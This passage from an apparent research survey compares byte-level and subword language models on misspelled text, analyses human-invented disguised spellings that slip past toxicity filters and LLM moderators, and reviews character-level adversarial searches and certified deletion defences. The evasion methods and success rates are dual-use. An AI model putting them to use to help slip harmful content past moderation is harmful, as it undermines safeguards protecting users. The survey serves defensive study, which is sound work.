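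More training data made the subword model Llama 3.1 about as robust as the byte-level BLT to some alterations. Llama 3.1 nearly matched BLT on both changes of case and on deletions, and it beat BLT on spaced-out capitals, but BLT stayed 5 points ahead on repeated characters. This may be because capitals and spaced-out words are common on the web, so a larger collection contains more of them, while even a huge collection lacks most of the strings that random repetition produces. Llama 3.1's training text also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more text from that of more varied text.

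The all-capitals scores show that edit distance matters little when the training text includes the alteration. BLT retained 94% of its performance on passages in all capitals, where the byte for nearly every letter changes, but only 60% when one character in ten was deleted, which makes far fewer changes.

### H-Net against a subword model

Hwang and colleagues tested smaller models on the same five alterations. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered educational web text, with no added noise, and matched the models' computation per byte.

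| Model | Parameters | Clean (%) | Altered (%) | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | 760 million | 54.5 | 30.9 | 20.2 |
| Plain byte-level Transformer | 210 million | 40.5 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| H-Net, fixed groups of six bytes | 850 million | 54.7 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| H-Net, one stage | 680 million | 55.5 | 36.4 | 37.2 |
| H-Net, two stages | 870 million | 57.4 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
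| Larger subword Transformer | 1.3 billion | 58.0 | 32.3 | 22.2 |
| Larger H-Net, two stages | 1.6 billion | 62.2 | 40.9 | 42.8 |

The plain byte-level Transformer retained more of its performance than the subword model only because it started from a lower score. On clean text, it scored 15.5 points above chance, compared with 29.5 for the subword model. It offers no advantage on altered text and performs much worse on text with normal spelling.

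The two-stage H-Net, which groups its chunks into larger chunks, outperformed the subword model on clean text, and by a wider margin on altered text.

| Alteration | Larger subword Transformer (%) | Larger H-Net, two stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spaced-out capitals | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| Deleted characters | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Random case | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Repeated characters | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| All capitals | 43.0 | 61.7 |

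About four fifths of H-Net's overall 8.6-point lead comes from the two alterations that change case. It scored 61.7% on all-capitals text, against 62.2% on clean text. On average over the other three alterations, H-Net leads by only 2.7 points and neither model scores far above chance. For an application that receives normal capitalisation but misspelled words, the benefit is likely to be closer to 2.7 points than to 8.6.

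The results also cast doubt on the idea that well-placed boundaries limit the effect of wrong letters. If a model always groups six bytes together, one deleted letter shifts every later boundary. Yet the version of H-Net with fixed groups scored 31.2% on deletions and 29.6% on repetitions, while the one-stage version with learned boundaries scored 31.1% and 29.9%. These figures show no sign of a benefit from learned boundaries, although a modest one could go unnoticed with scores this close to chance. All the byte-level models of this size, with or without chunks, retained 34% to 39% of their performance.

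*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that changing the target chunk length during training makes H-Net more robust on this test. The method holds the target at 5 bytes per chunk for the first 60% of training, then raises it steadily to 6.5, while the standard H-Net keeps it at 6 throughout. The new target averages about 5.3, so the benefit may come from shorter chunks rather than from changing the target.

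Subword models also did much better in BLT's test than in H-Net's. The subword model with 8 billion parameters retained 59% of its performance, while the larger of the two subword models in H-Net's test retained 22%. The 8-billion-parameter model was bigger and was trained on ten times as many tokens, from a wider range of sources. Model size, training data or both evidently affect a subword model's robustness at least as much as switching to bytes does at a fixed size.

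### Substitutions in TokSuite

*TokSuite* includes substitutions, which the noisy HellaSwag test lacks, and isolates the effect of the tokenizer better than the tests above. It trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same network design, training settings and mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Where two tokenizers shared a unit, their models started with the same embedding for it. One of the 14 used ByT5's byte-level input but was otherwise unrelated to ByT5.

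The table shows the relative drop in accuracy on English questions, written as a fraction.

| Alteration | Byte-level model | Average of all 14 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Spelling errors | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Repeated letters | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Deleted characters | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Misread characters | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Typos | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
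| Keyboard slips | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Spaced-out letters | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The byte-level model did best on spelling errors, which include wrong vowels and common misspellings. It was also better than average on homoglyphs, even though they introduce unfamiliar bytes. It was no better than average on misread characters, such as 0 for O or 1 for I, which are the closest thing in the table to leetspeak. It was also no better than average on typos such as "doctro" or on keyboard slips.

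Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful here, because the English part has 1,180 items spread over 42 kinds of change, or about 28 each, so 0.02 is about half an item. The researchers also trained a model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer from three different random starting points. Its drop on English noise, a category that includes typos and misread characters, was 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14. The byte-level model's lead on spelling errors and repeated letters is larger than the spread across those three runs, but its lead on homoglyphs is not.

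Almost every model failed when a space was inserted after each letter. The byte-level model answered 90% of the clean English questions correctly, so a relative drop of 0.69 leaves it at about 28%, barely above chance. It still receives the original letters in order, but access to single letters is evidently not enough if the model has learned from clean text that a space ends a word.

Outside English, the byte-level model's advantage was clearest in Turkish, which builds long words by adding endings. The model lost 0.10 to spelling errors, 0.13 to keyboard slips and 0.11 to typos, compared with averages of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.17. In Chinese, it lost 0.11 to misread characters, compared with an average of 0.24. It had no advantage on keyboard slips in Farsi, where it matched the average of 0.26, or in Italian, where it did slightly worse than average (0.22 against 0.18).

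All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model saw only 100 gigabytes of text, while the others saw between 216 and 477. This may have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers retrained four of the subword models on identical text and found that the models' robustness hardly changed, but they didn't retrain the byte-level model.

The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with only 32,000 English units. Its average drop across all kinds of change was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the byte-level model. *TokSuite* attributes this to consistency, because TokenMonster limits how many ways it can split the same word. On clean text, though, the TokenMonster model averaged 76% correct across the test, against 80% for the byte-level model. A subword model can apparently gain much of the robustness expected of byte-level models if its tokenizer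 splits similar spellings in similar ways.

*TokSuite* concludes that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. This fairly describes the average over all its categories, many of which have nothing to do with misspelling. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, but on English noise alone their drops were 0.20, 0.15 and 0.09. The 7-billion-parameter model also lost less there than the 1-billion-parameter byte-level model, whose drop was 0.14.

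Existing models trained on much more text show the same pattern. A version of BLT with a billion parameters lost 0.06 to English noise, and the subword model Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.08. Both averaged 0.21 over all categories. Two larger subword models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, had no measurable loss from English noise (0.01 and −0.03). The questions are very easy, such as naming the capital of France, so these scores show that the models can still recognise a damaged question, but not that they could reason through a longer one.

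The paper also states that BLT is less robust than the paper's own byte-level model. Its averages don't support this, since BLT's drop was 0.21 and the other model's was 0.22. The statement better fits Bolmo, a byte-level model that other researchers converted from a subword model. Bolmo's small version lost 0.23 to English noise, more than any of the 14 models, and its large version lost 0.11.

Another experiment changed how a subword model's answers are scored without changing its input. It used a published method that converts the model's subword probabilities into exact byte probabilities without retraining. For the model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer, this cut the average relative drop in accuracy from 0.26 to 0.17 but left the drop on English noise at 0.16. It also lowered clean accuracy from 86% to 65%. Together, these figures suggest that accuracy on altered questions fell from about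 64% to 54%, even though the relative drop was smaller.

### Editing letters is a different skill

Researchers often support claims about byte-level models with CUTE, which tests whether a model can follow instructions about spelling. One item asks the model to replace a with m in "page", giving "pmge". The question itself is spelled normally, so CUTE measures whether a model knows and can manipulate the letters of a word, while the noisy HellaSwag test measures whether it understands a passage whose letters have already been changed.

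Pagnoni and colleagues reported a CUTE score of 54.1% for BLT, 27.5% for the Llama 3 model trained on the same data, and 20.0% for Llama 3.1. BLT spelled out 99.9% of words correctly, compared with 1.1% for Llama 3. BLT was less accurate at editing words, getting 48.7% of letter substitutions right, 11.5% of letter swaps and 7.6% of letter insertions. The overall scores may understate the subword models' ability. Both Llama models scored 0% on whether a word contains a given letter, where random yes-or-no answers would get about half right, so they probably failed to answer in the expected form. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might help subword models.

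In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) asked whether chunking itself limits this skill. They trained small models from scratch on English text. Some layers in these models process every byte, while others update only one position per word. They then trained each model further, either on CUTE examples alone or on ordinary text with 1% CUTE examples mixed in. The table gives the CUTE scores of their larger models, which have 24 layers and about 400 million parameters.

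| Model | CUTE examples alone (%) | Mixed with ordinary text (%) | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer works on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers alternate | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| One block of word layers, closest to BLT and Bolmo | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Subword | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 |

All the byte-level designs could learn to edit letters when training focused on that skill. When letter editing made up only a small part of training, the design closest to BLT did worse than the subword model. In their smaller models, Edman and Fraser traced the difference to attention. A model with ten word-level layers out of twelve scored 0.0% after training on CUTE alone. Including every byte in those layers' attention raised the score to 64.0%, whereas applying only their feed-forward networks to every byte raised it to 1.4%. Editing a word apparently requires information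 to pass directly between its letters through most of the network.

Models that are better at manipulating letters aren't reliably better at understanding altered text. Training on sixteen times as much text as Llama 3 helped Llama 3.1 on the noisy HellaSwag test (64.3% against 56.9%) but not on CUTE, which tests letter manipulation and where it scored lower. Bolmo shows the opposite pattern. Edman and Fraser cite a CUTE score of 78.6% for it, well above BLT's 54.1%, but in *TokSuite* even the large Bolmo lost more to English noise than the small BLT did. Bolmo's training also included CUTE examples, and the subword model it came from already scored 72.9%, so bytes can account for at most about 6 points of its CUTE score.

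Chunking also affects editing and understanding differently. It made editing harder in Edman and Fraser's experiments, but in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the two-stage H-Net understood altered passages better than the plain byte-level Transformer with the same amount of computation. Chunking let H-Net have four times as many parameters without using more computation, and a stronger language model can infer more from the words that remain legible, even if it can't list the letters of the damaged word it is filling in.

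## How do the spellings people invent differ from generated ones?

Most robustness tests use spellings that a program has altered by rule. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists four main benchmarks that use misspellings to attack models, and all four generate them with a program called TextBugger. It deletes letters, swaps neighbouring ones, and replaces letters with ones on nearby keys or with similar-looking symbols. People often spell differently from TextBugger, so scores on these benchmarks are not a reliable guide to how models handle real disguises.

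A rule treats every word alike, so the probability q(w′ | w) that it turns a word w into w′ is fixed. For a human writer the probability depends on more:

q(w′ | w, c, g, t)

Here c is the surrounding text, g is the group the writer belongs to, and t is the date. Writers respell some words and leave most unchanged. They may pick a form that readers can sound out, one that looks right, or one they have seen others use. Some capitalise part of a word to bring out another word inside it, as in "democRATs", which only makes sense as a political insult. Writers also adapt their spellings to filters, so q depends on the model that processes their text.

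Much unusual spelling isn't meant to hide anything. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. On Twitter, about a quarter of words were missing from a reference vocabulary, but so were 17% of the words in edited English. A filter that treated every unknown word as disguised would flag a lot of ordinary writing.

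### Collecting and grouping real spellings

In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from over 18 million sentences in nine datasets, including tweets, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries. They chose datasets with offensive content because they expected many altered spellings there, but most of the words they collected are not abusive.

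To group the spellings, they adapted Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, one for each set of similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The adapted version also converts look-alike symbols to letters, such as 0 to o, and keeps the first k + 1 letters instead of one. With k = 1, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

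If S(v, k) is the code of a word v, the respellings of w are the collected words

G(w) = { v : S(v, k) = S(w, k) and D(v, w) ≤ d }

where D is edit distance and d is a limit on it. Raising k or lowering d gives fewer wrong matches but misses more real respellings. Le and colleagues used k = 1 and d = 1 in their main experiments. These settings exclude "dirrrty", which needs two insertions, and would exclude "skool", whose second letter differs from that of "school". The experiments therefore tested people's milder inventions. The formula also lets in some words that aren't respellings at all. "Dirt", for example, has the same code as "dirty" and is one edit away.

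### How many generated spellings do people write?

Le and colleagues compared their collection with the output of three generators: TextBugger, VIPER (which adds accents to letters) and DeepWordBug (which substitutes homoglyphs). For Reddit, they generated all the variants of five common offensive words and counted those that at least 50 different commenters had used. For online news, they started from more than 3,000 offensive words and counted the variants that occurred in a set of 34 million comments.

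| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in online news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |
| Collected from people | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |

The two columns use different word lists and different cut-offs, so TextBugger's fall from 51.6% to 7.1% doesn't mean that news readers spell more conventionally than Reddit users. The fall may instead occur because people invent many spellings for only a few words, while TextBugger makes about 50 variants of a word in either list. The human collection has about 65 variants for each of the five common words, but only about 10 per word in the longer list.

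TextBugger produced 11,000 spellings that news commenters had used, not far short of the 16,000 from the human collection. But its other 141,000 spellings appear nowhere in the 34 million comments, so a test set drawn at random from its output would consist mostly of spellings that no commenter used.

People may still use a spelling that is missing from those comments, though. People had written every spelling in the last row of the table somewhere, but 44% of those spellings didn't appear in the news comments. If real spellings among TextBugger's output were equally hard to find, the true share would be about 7.1 / 55.7, or 13%. This correction is rough, and the search could also overcount. TextBugger turns "dumb" into "dub", for example, and a search would count "dub" as found even if the commenters were writing about music.

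### Which spellings look human

Le and colleagues showed crowd workers and professional annotators a toxic comment and two altered versions of it, one using collected spellings and one using TextBugger's. Both versions had already fooled a BERT classifier. The participants chose which version better kept the meaning and which one a person was more likely to have written, or answered that they couldn't decide.

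Judges preferred the collected spellings in both comparisons, by more than 50% on meaning and 40% on how human they seemed. If these figures are relative to an even split, as others in the paper are, the judges chose the collected spellings about 75% and 70% of the time.

The judges said they found "faiilure" easier to understand than "faioure" and preferred spellings that kept the sound of the word. Some relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, or searched Reddit to see whether anyone used the spelling. They also noticed which words had changed. TextBugger had turned "edited" into "ewited", though a person has little reason to disguise that word.

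### What the spellings do to classifiers

Le and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. An attack program then replaced the words that most affected the classifier's prediction, choosing the available spelling that lowered its confidence most, until the prediction changed. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that the program changed, averaged over the three tasks. In the last two columns, software first removed accents and homoglyphs and corrected spelling.

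| Source of the spellings | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT after clean-up | RoBERTa after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83 | 79 | 69 | 64 |
| Collected from people | 75 | 85 | 63 | 84 |

Human spellings did more damage than TextBugger's to RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals from small letters, but less to this version of BERT, which ignores case and so receives "democRATs" as "democrats". Clean-up barely helped RoBERTa against the human spellings, but it easily undid accents and homoglyphs. It cut the success rates of VIPER and DeepWordBug to between 1% and 18% on every task, because their rules can be run in reverse.

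Le and colleagues showed the difference more clearly with a small convolutional classifier that receives only the sound code of each word. Spellings collected from people changed 2% to 15% of its predictions, depending on the task. When the attack could also use spellings generated by TextBugger, it changed 86% on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying. The low figures are partly due to the collection itself, which contains only spellings that share a sound code with the original word. The result is therefore weaker evidence about spellings that people choose for their look or meaning.

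All of these rates describe a program that can try many spellings against the classifier, which most people who post comments can't do. Le and colleagues got closer to ordinary use. They randomly replaced words in 200 toxic comments with collected spellings and submitted the comments to Perspective, a Google service that news sites and forums use to score comments for toxicity. The precision they report fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the text altered, and to 0.82 with half altered. Since all 200 comments were toxic, this figure is presumably the share that Perspective caught.

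### CrypText and NoisyHate

In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) turned the collection into a searchable database with more than 2 million distinct words in over 400,000 sound groups. This total includes correctly spelled words, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 600,000. Perspective's accuracy fell by nearly 10% when the researchers used spellings from the database to alter a quarter of the text.

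The database also shows that a respelling can express an opinion. Of the tweets from November 2021 that a search for "vaccine" returned, 46% were negative. Adding the altered spellings of the word to the search raised this to 61%. For "democrats" the share rose from 67% to 87%, and for "republicans" from 66% to 84%. A test that inserts real spellings at random is still unrealistic because it ignores this connection. It may put a sneering form of "vaccine" into a neutral sentence, where few people would write it, and the sentence may then need a different label.

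Ye, Le and Lee (2025) argue in *NoisyHate* that generated alterations don't capture all the traits of human ones. They built a test set of toxic-speech examples from spellings found online and had crowd workers check it. According to the first version, *NoisyHate* (2023), these checks cut the set from 2,120 sentences to 1,707 and then to 1,339, so more than a third of the candidates failed even though people had written the spellings.

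Perspective scored 0.814 on the clean sentences and 0.672 on the altered ones, where BERT scored 0.557. Perspective's 14-point loss is larger than either of the losses from random replacement of a quarter of the text. The texts and measures differ, so the three figures give only a rough range for how much human spellings lowered this service's scores at the time.

### Newer models

Recent language models still have more trouble with real accidental misspellings than with some generated ones. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, gave maths questions to six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Human typos, taken from the Wikipedia edits collected for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, lowered accuracy by about 8%. This was a larger drop than inserted punctuation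 caused, and larger than that from typos a program had placed in important words to cause wrong answers. The kinds of noise may have altered different amounts of text, but Zhao and colleagues' results for Gemma, described earlier, support the same conclusion.

Alavi and colleagues also had each model answer each question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. Voting raised accuracy on both clean and misspelled questions, but the gap between them remained. Even with 25 answers, the human typos typically turned more than 10% of the correct results into wrong ones. Repeating the question evidently averages out some random mistakes but doesn't correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

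Spellings that people disguise on purpose are harder to study because someone has to find them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that seven language models could still read and flag most English sentences with altered spellings, though a researcher had altered them for the test.

The best evidence on spellings from real posts is in Chinese, where writers often replace a character with one that sounds similar. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) generated such replacements by rule and found that the leading models of the time performed poorly on them. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Pronunciation* that rules based on standard pronunciation produce simple, predictable substitutions. Users often choose a character that matches only approximately, with a different tone or a similar consonant. For example, some dialects merge n and l, so their speakers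 may hear two sounds as the same when a pronunciation table lists them as different.

Guo and colleagues therefore collected 500 comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Every comment contains a sound-based respelling. Half are offensive, and half are harmless comments with playful spellings or typing errors, so a model can't do well by treating every odd spelling as suspicious.

| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) |
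|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 132 | 16 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | 107 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 104 | 38 |

The model that missed the fewest offensive comments still missed 42% of them. Models missed more when asked to reason step by step, with GPT-4o missing 157. In one case, it interpreted a comment meaning "this idiot has gone crazy" as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind, and the reasoning it generated only supported that interpretation. GPT-4o missed fewer (125) when the prompt also gave the pronunciation in Latin letters, so part of the difficulty was converting the characters to sounds.

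These figures don't isolate the effect of spelling, because the comments have no clean versions for comparison. GPT-4o might have missed some of them in standard spelling too. The comments were also public on the platform, so the sample probably contains more disguises that the platform's filter missed than ones it caught. All five models are also now old.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on clean and altered versions of each post. The alterations change how Chinese characters look by splitting them into parts or replacing the parts with similar shapes from other scripts. People identified the original character 99% of the time, even without context. The researchers made these changes by rule from a hand-checked list, although some of the 980 source posts already contained disguises that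 users had invented.

After the posts were altered, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts that they flagged rose by 4.7. Accuracy in sorting posts into four categories fell by 5 points. The models kept only 75.7% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by less than this suggests because they also corrected some earlier mistakes. On a smaller, balanced part of the test, accuracy on the original posts was about 65%. If that holds for the whole test, the models lost about 16 correct answers per 100 posts and gained about 11. Many of these changes probably occurred because the posts were borderline. Two human annotators also often disagreed about the categories, with an agreement of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

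The models lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when only the unimportant words changed, and 22.7% when only the decisive words changed. Accuracy fell by 2.1 and 4.4 points, respectively. So altered spelling hid some of the evidence, but it also caused errors when the evidence was intact. Warning the models that a post might contain disguised characters recovered only 1 to 1.5 percentage points of the correct decisions.

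The older gap has therefore not closed, at least in Chinese. It is harder to tell whether it has narrowed. Wang and colleagues found a modest increase in missed posts, but their disguises came from a fixed list, and the posts that people disguised themselves were tested on weaker models. No one seems to have published results on NoisyHate's English sentences for the language models of 2025 and 2026. These tests also don't isolate the effect of reading characters or bytes instead of subwords, so it is unclear whether byte-level models' advantage on some generated noise extends to spellings that people invent.

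### Spellings go out of date

A collection of human spellings reflects how people wrote at the time. Several of the datasets behind Le and colleagues' 2022 collection date from 2017 and 2018. Models change too. *NoisyHate* reports that Perspective could by then handle most of the altered spellings from older papers, and predicts that writers will come up with new ones. Once a test's spellings have leaked into training data, a rising score may show only that the model has learned them.

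*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao et al., 2026) treats this drift as a training problem, in which a detector must learn one type of alteration after another. A detector that is never updated becomes outdated, but one trained only on the newest type can lose its ability to read earlier ones. The system therefore stores some old examples and trains the updated detector to represent them as the previous version did. However, the paper's nine types of alteration are generated with tools and introduced in a set order, whereas real writers vary the spelling of a particular word, return to old forms, and respond to what the detector has just learned.

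An evaluator can check how far a collection V has aged by taking new text from date t and counting how often each altered spelling v occurs in it. If that count is nₜ(v), the share of current usage that the collection still covers is

C(t) = Σ nₜ(v) over v in V / Σ nₜ(v) over all v

Someone has to read a sample of the new text to get the denominator, because a search for known spellings cannot find new ones. Automatic collection has a milder form of the same problem. Le and colleagues set up a crawler to add new spellings from Twitter to their database, but a search by sound can still miss a new spelling that resembles the original word only visually. It is unclear how quickly C(t) falls in practice.

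A test set of human spellings should therefore list the dates of its source texts, and a reported score should include the date of the test, since a service such as Perspective can change without changing its name. If the spellings are replaced and a model scores lower on the 2026 edition of a test than on the 2023 edition, the new spellings may be less familiar to the model or just harder to read. Having people read both editions would help distinguish these explanations, as would running an old, unchanged model on both.

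## How bad can the worst case be, and can it be bounded?

Tests with random alterations measure a model's average accuracy. Someone disguising a word needs only one spelling that works, so for obfuscated text the accuracy that matters may be the accuracy after the most damaging change allowed. With f and y as before, D for edit distance, and 1{…} equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is

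worst-case accuracy at k edits = E[ min 1{f(x′) = y} over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ k ]

Worst-case accuracy can be far below average accuracy. A 100-character message written in a 70-character alphabet has 6,900 possible single-character substitutions. A model that misclassifies the message after five of them is right on 99.9% of random substitutions, but its worst-case accuracy on that message is zero.

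### Search and proof

Trying every variant of a text would find the worst case, but the number of variants grows quickly with the number of edits. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a short film-review sentence, "you 've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 variants with up to three keyboard slips. The number is much larger if any character may appear anywhere. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports up to 85,686 variants of a single news item at one edit, which implies billions at two.

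Researchers therefore approach the worst case from both sides. A search tries promising variants until one changes the model's answer. If it succeeds, the model has failed, but if it doesn't, a better search might. A certificate is a proof that no variant within k edits changes the answer. The proof can also be out of reach when the answer is in fact stable, so a missing certificate doesn't show that a model is vulnerable, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out. Counting only correct answers,

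certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under search

### What searches find

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used a character-level model's gradients to estimate which substitutions would raise its loss most. This requires full access to the model, so it suits developers testing their own systems. They tested a classifier for AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics. It misclassified 8.27% of the clean items, but the search fooled it 98.16% of the time. In one example, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the predicted topic of a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

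The altered items were still legible. In a related run, the search changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about ten in a typical item, and the median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also retrained the classifier. Adding random substitutions to the training text lowered the search's success rate only to 95.63%, while adding substitutions chosen by gradient lowered it to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on clean text. Earlier experiments showed that training on random noise can help a lot against random noise, but here it gave almost no protection against a search.

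For a fair comparison, guided and random changes should alter the same places in the text. Chan and colleagues pair each guided token substitution with a random one at the same position.

The estimate of the worst case also depends on how good the search is. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search called Charmer and compared it with older ones on the same BERT classifier for AG News.

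| Search | Success rate | Average edits |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.8 |
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.7 |

An evaluator who had run only TextBugger would have concluded that the classifier withstands about half of all attempts. Charmer also succeeded more than 95% of the time against classifiers built on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models from 2023. When the researchers tested spelling correctors as a defence, lifting one restriction on the permitted changes could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

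### A certificate from random deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain a certificate by holding a vote:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each character independently with probability p.
2. Run a classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer, and call its share of the votes μ.

The proof rests on the fact that an altered character can affect only the copies in which it survives. Suppose someone replaces r characters. With probability pʳ, a copy loses all r of them, and what remains is the same whether the copy came from the original text or the altered one. The other copies make up a share of 1 − pʳ. Even if all of them counted for the winning answer before the change and against it afterwards, the winning answer would keep at least

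μ − (1 − pʳ) = μ − 1 + pʳ

The answer stands if this share is still at least the decision threshold ν, which is ½ when there are two labels of equal standing. That requires pʳ ≥ 1 + ν − μ. Because log p is negative, taking logarithms and dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the largest whole number of edits is

r = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p ⌋

Insertions and deletions do less harm than substitutions, so the same radius covers them. If one character is inserted, a copy loses it with probability p, so the winning answer keeps at least pμ. This exceeds the bound for one substitution by (1 − p)(1 − μ), which is never negative. If one character is deleted, the bound is (μ − 1 + p)/p, which is also higher than the substitution bound.

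With p = 0.9, ν = 0.5 and a vote of μ = 0.99, the formula gives log 0.51 / log 0.9 = 6.39, so the certificate covers six edits. With μ = 0.9, it gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so the certificate covers four. A unanimous vote (μ = 1) gives log 0.5 / log 0.9 = 6.58, so the certificate can't cover more than six edits with these values of p and ν.

A text of n characters has 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns, so the system samples a few thousand copies and uses a cautious lower estimate of μ. The certificate then holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The certificate applies to the whole voting system, but the classifier inside may still be fragile when used alone. That classifier needs training on texts with deletions, because ordinary classifiers generally do badly on them.

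### What the certificate costs

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a network that reads program files as raw bytes and labels them harmless or malicious. Without deletion, MalConv classified 98.9% of files correctly. The table compares their results for one collection of files with the formula's limit and shows how much of a 140-character message would remain at the same deletion rate.

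| Deletion probability p | Most edits possible (μ = 1) | Median edits certified | Clean accuracy | Characters left of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% | 14 |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% | 7 |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% | 1.4 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% | 0.1 |

The median certificates are at or near the limit, so raising them much would require deleting more text, not improving the classifier. The limit is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), where p is the proportion of text deleted, so doubling the number of certified edits requires halving the text that remains.

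Program files are long enough to tolerate heavy random deletion. The median certificate of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file's length, which suggests files of around 250,000 bytes, and deleting 99.5% of such a file still leaves 1,250. In a 140-character message, deleting each character with probability p = 0.9 leaves 14 scattered characters on average, and a six-letter word survives intact in only one copy in a million. Replacing a Latin o with a Cyrillic о also counts as two byte edits, so a six-byte certificate covers only three such homoglyphs.

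### Deleting words instead of characters

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted the method to text classification with any number of labels. If μ′ is the runner-up's share of the vote, the radius becomes

r = ⌊ log(1 + (μ′ − μ)/2) / log p ⌋

They deleted whole words in their experiments and counted edits in whole words. This suits substitutions within a word much better, because changing "important" to "imp0rt@nt" counts as one edit, however many letters change. Spacing out letters is a problem, though, because "s c h o o l" replaces one word with six and so counts as six edits.

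The median certificate covered two words on AG News items, averaging 38 words, and eight on a set of news articles averaging 385. Length wasn't the only factor. Film reviews and emails both averaged about 230 words, but the median was two words for judging the sentiment of the reviews and six for detecting spam. The researchers note that a text's sentiment may depend on a single adjective. Voting lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, with the largest loss on film reviews.

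The voting system also did better against DeepWordBug, an actual search that alters characters. Its accuracy on AG News fell to 56.9%, compared with 43.5% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. This comparison probably overstates the voting system's advantage, because each of its answers took 100 runs of the model and the researchers counted any search that lasted ten minutes as a failed attack.

A fixed deletion rate is a compromise between short and long texts. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate rise with length, which increased the average certified radius by more than 50%. How much accuracy is lost for a larger radius depends on the task. Raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% increased the average radius for spam detection from 0.53 to 11.58 words, while accuracy fell from 98.15% to 97.69%. For predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews, the same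 change increased the radius from 0.16 to 1.41 words and reduced accuracy from 67.89% to 48.40%.

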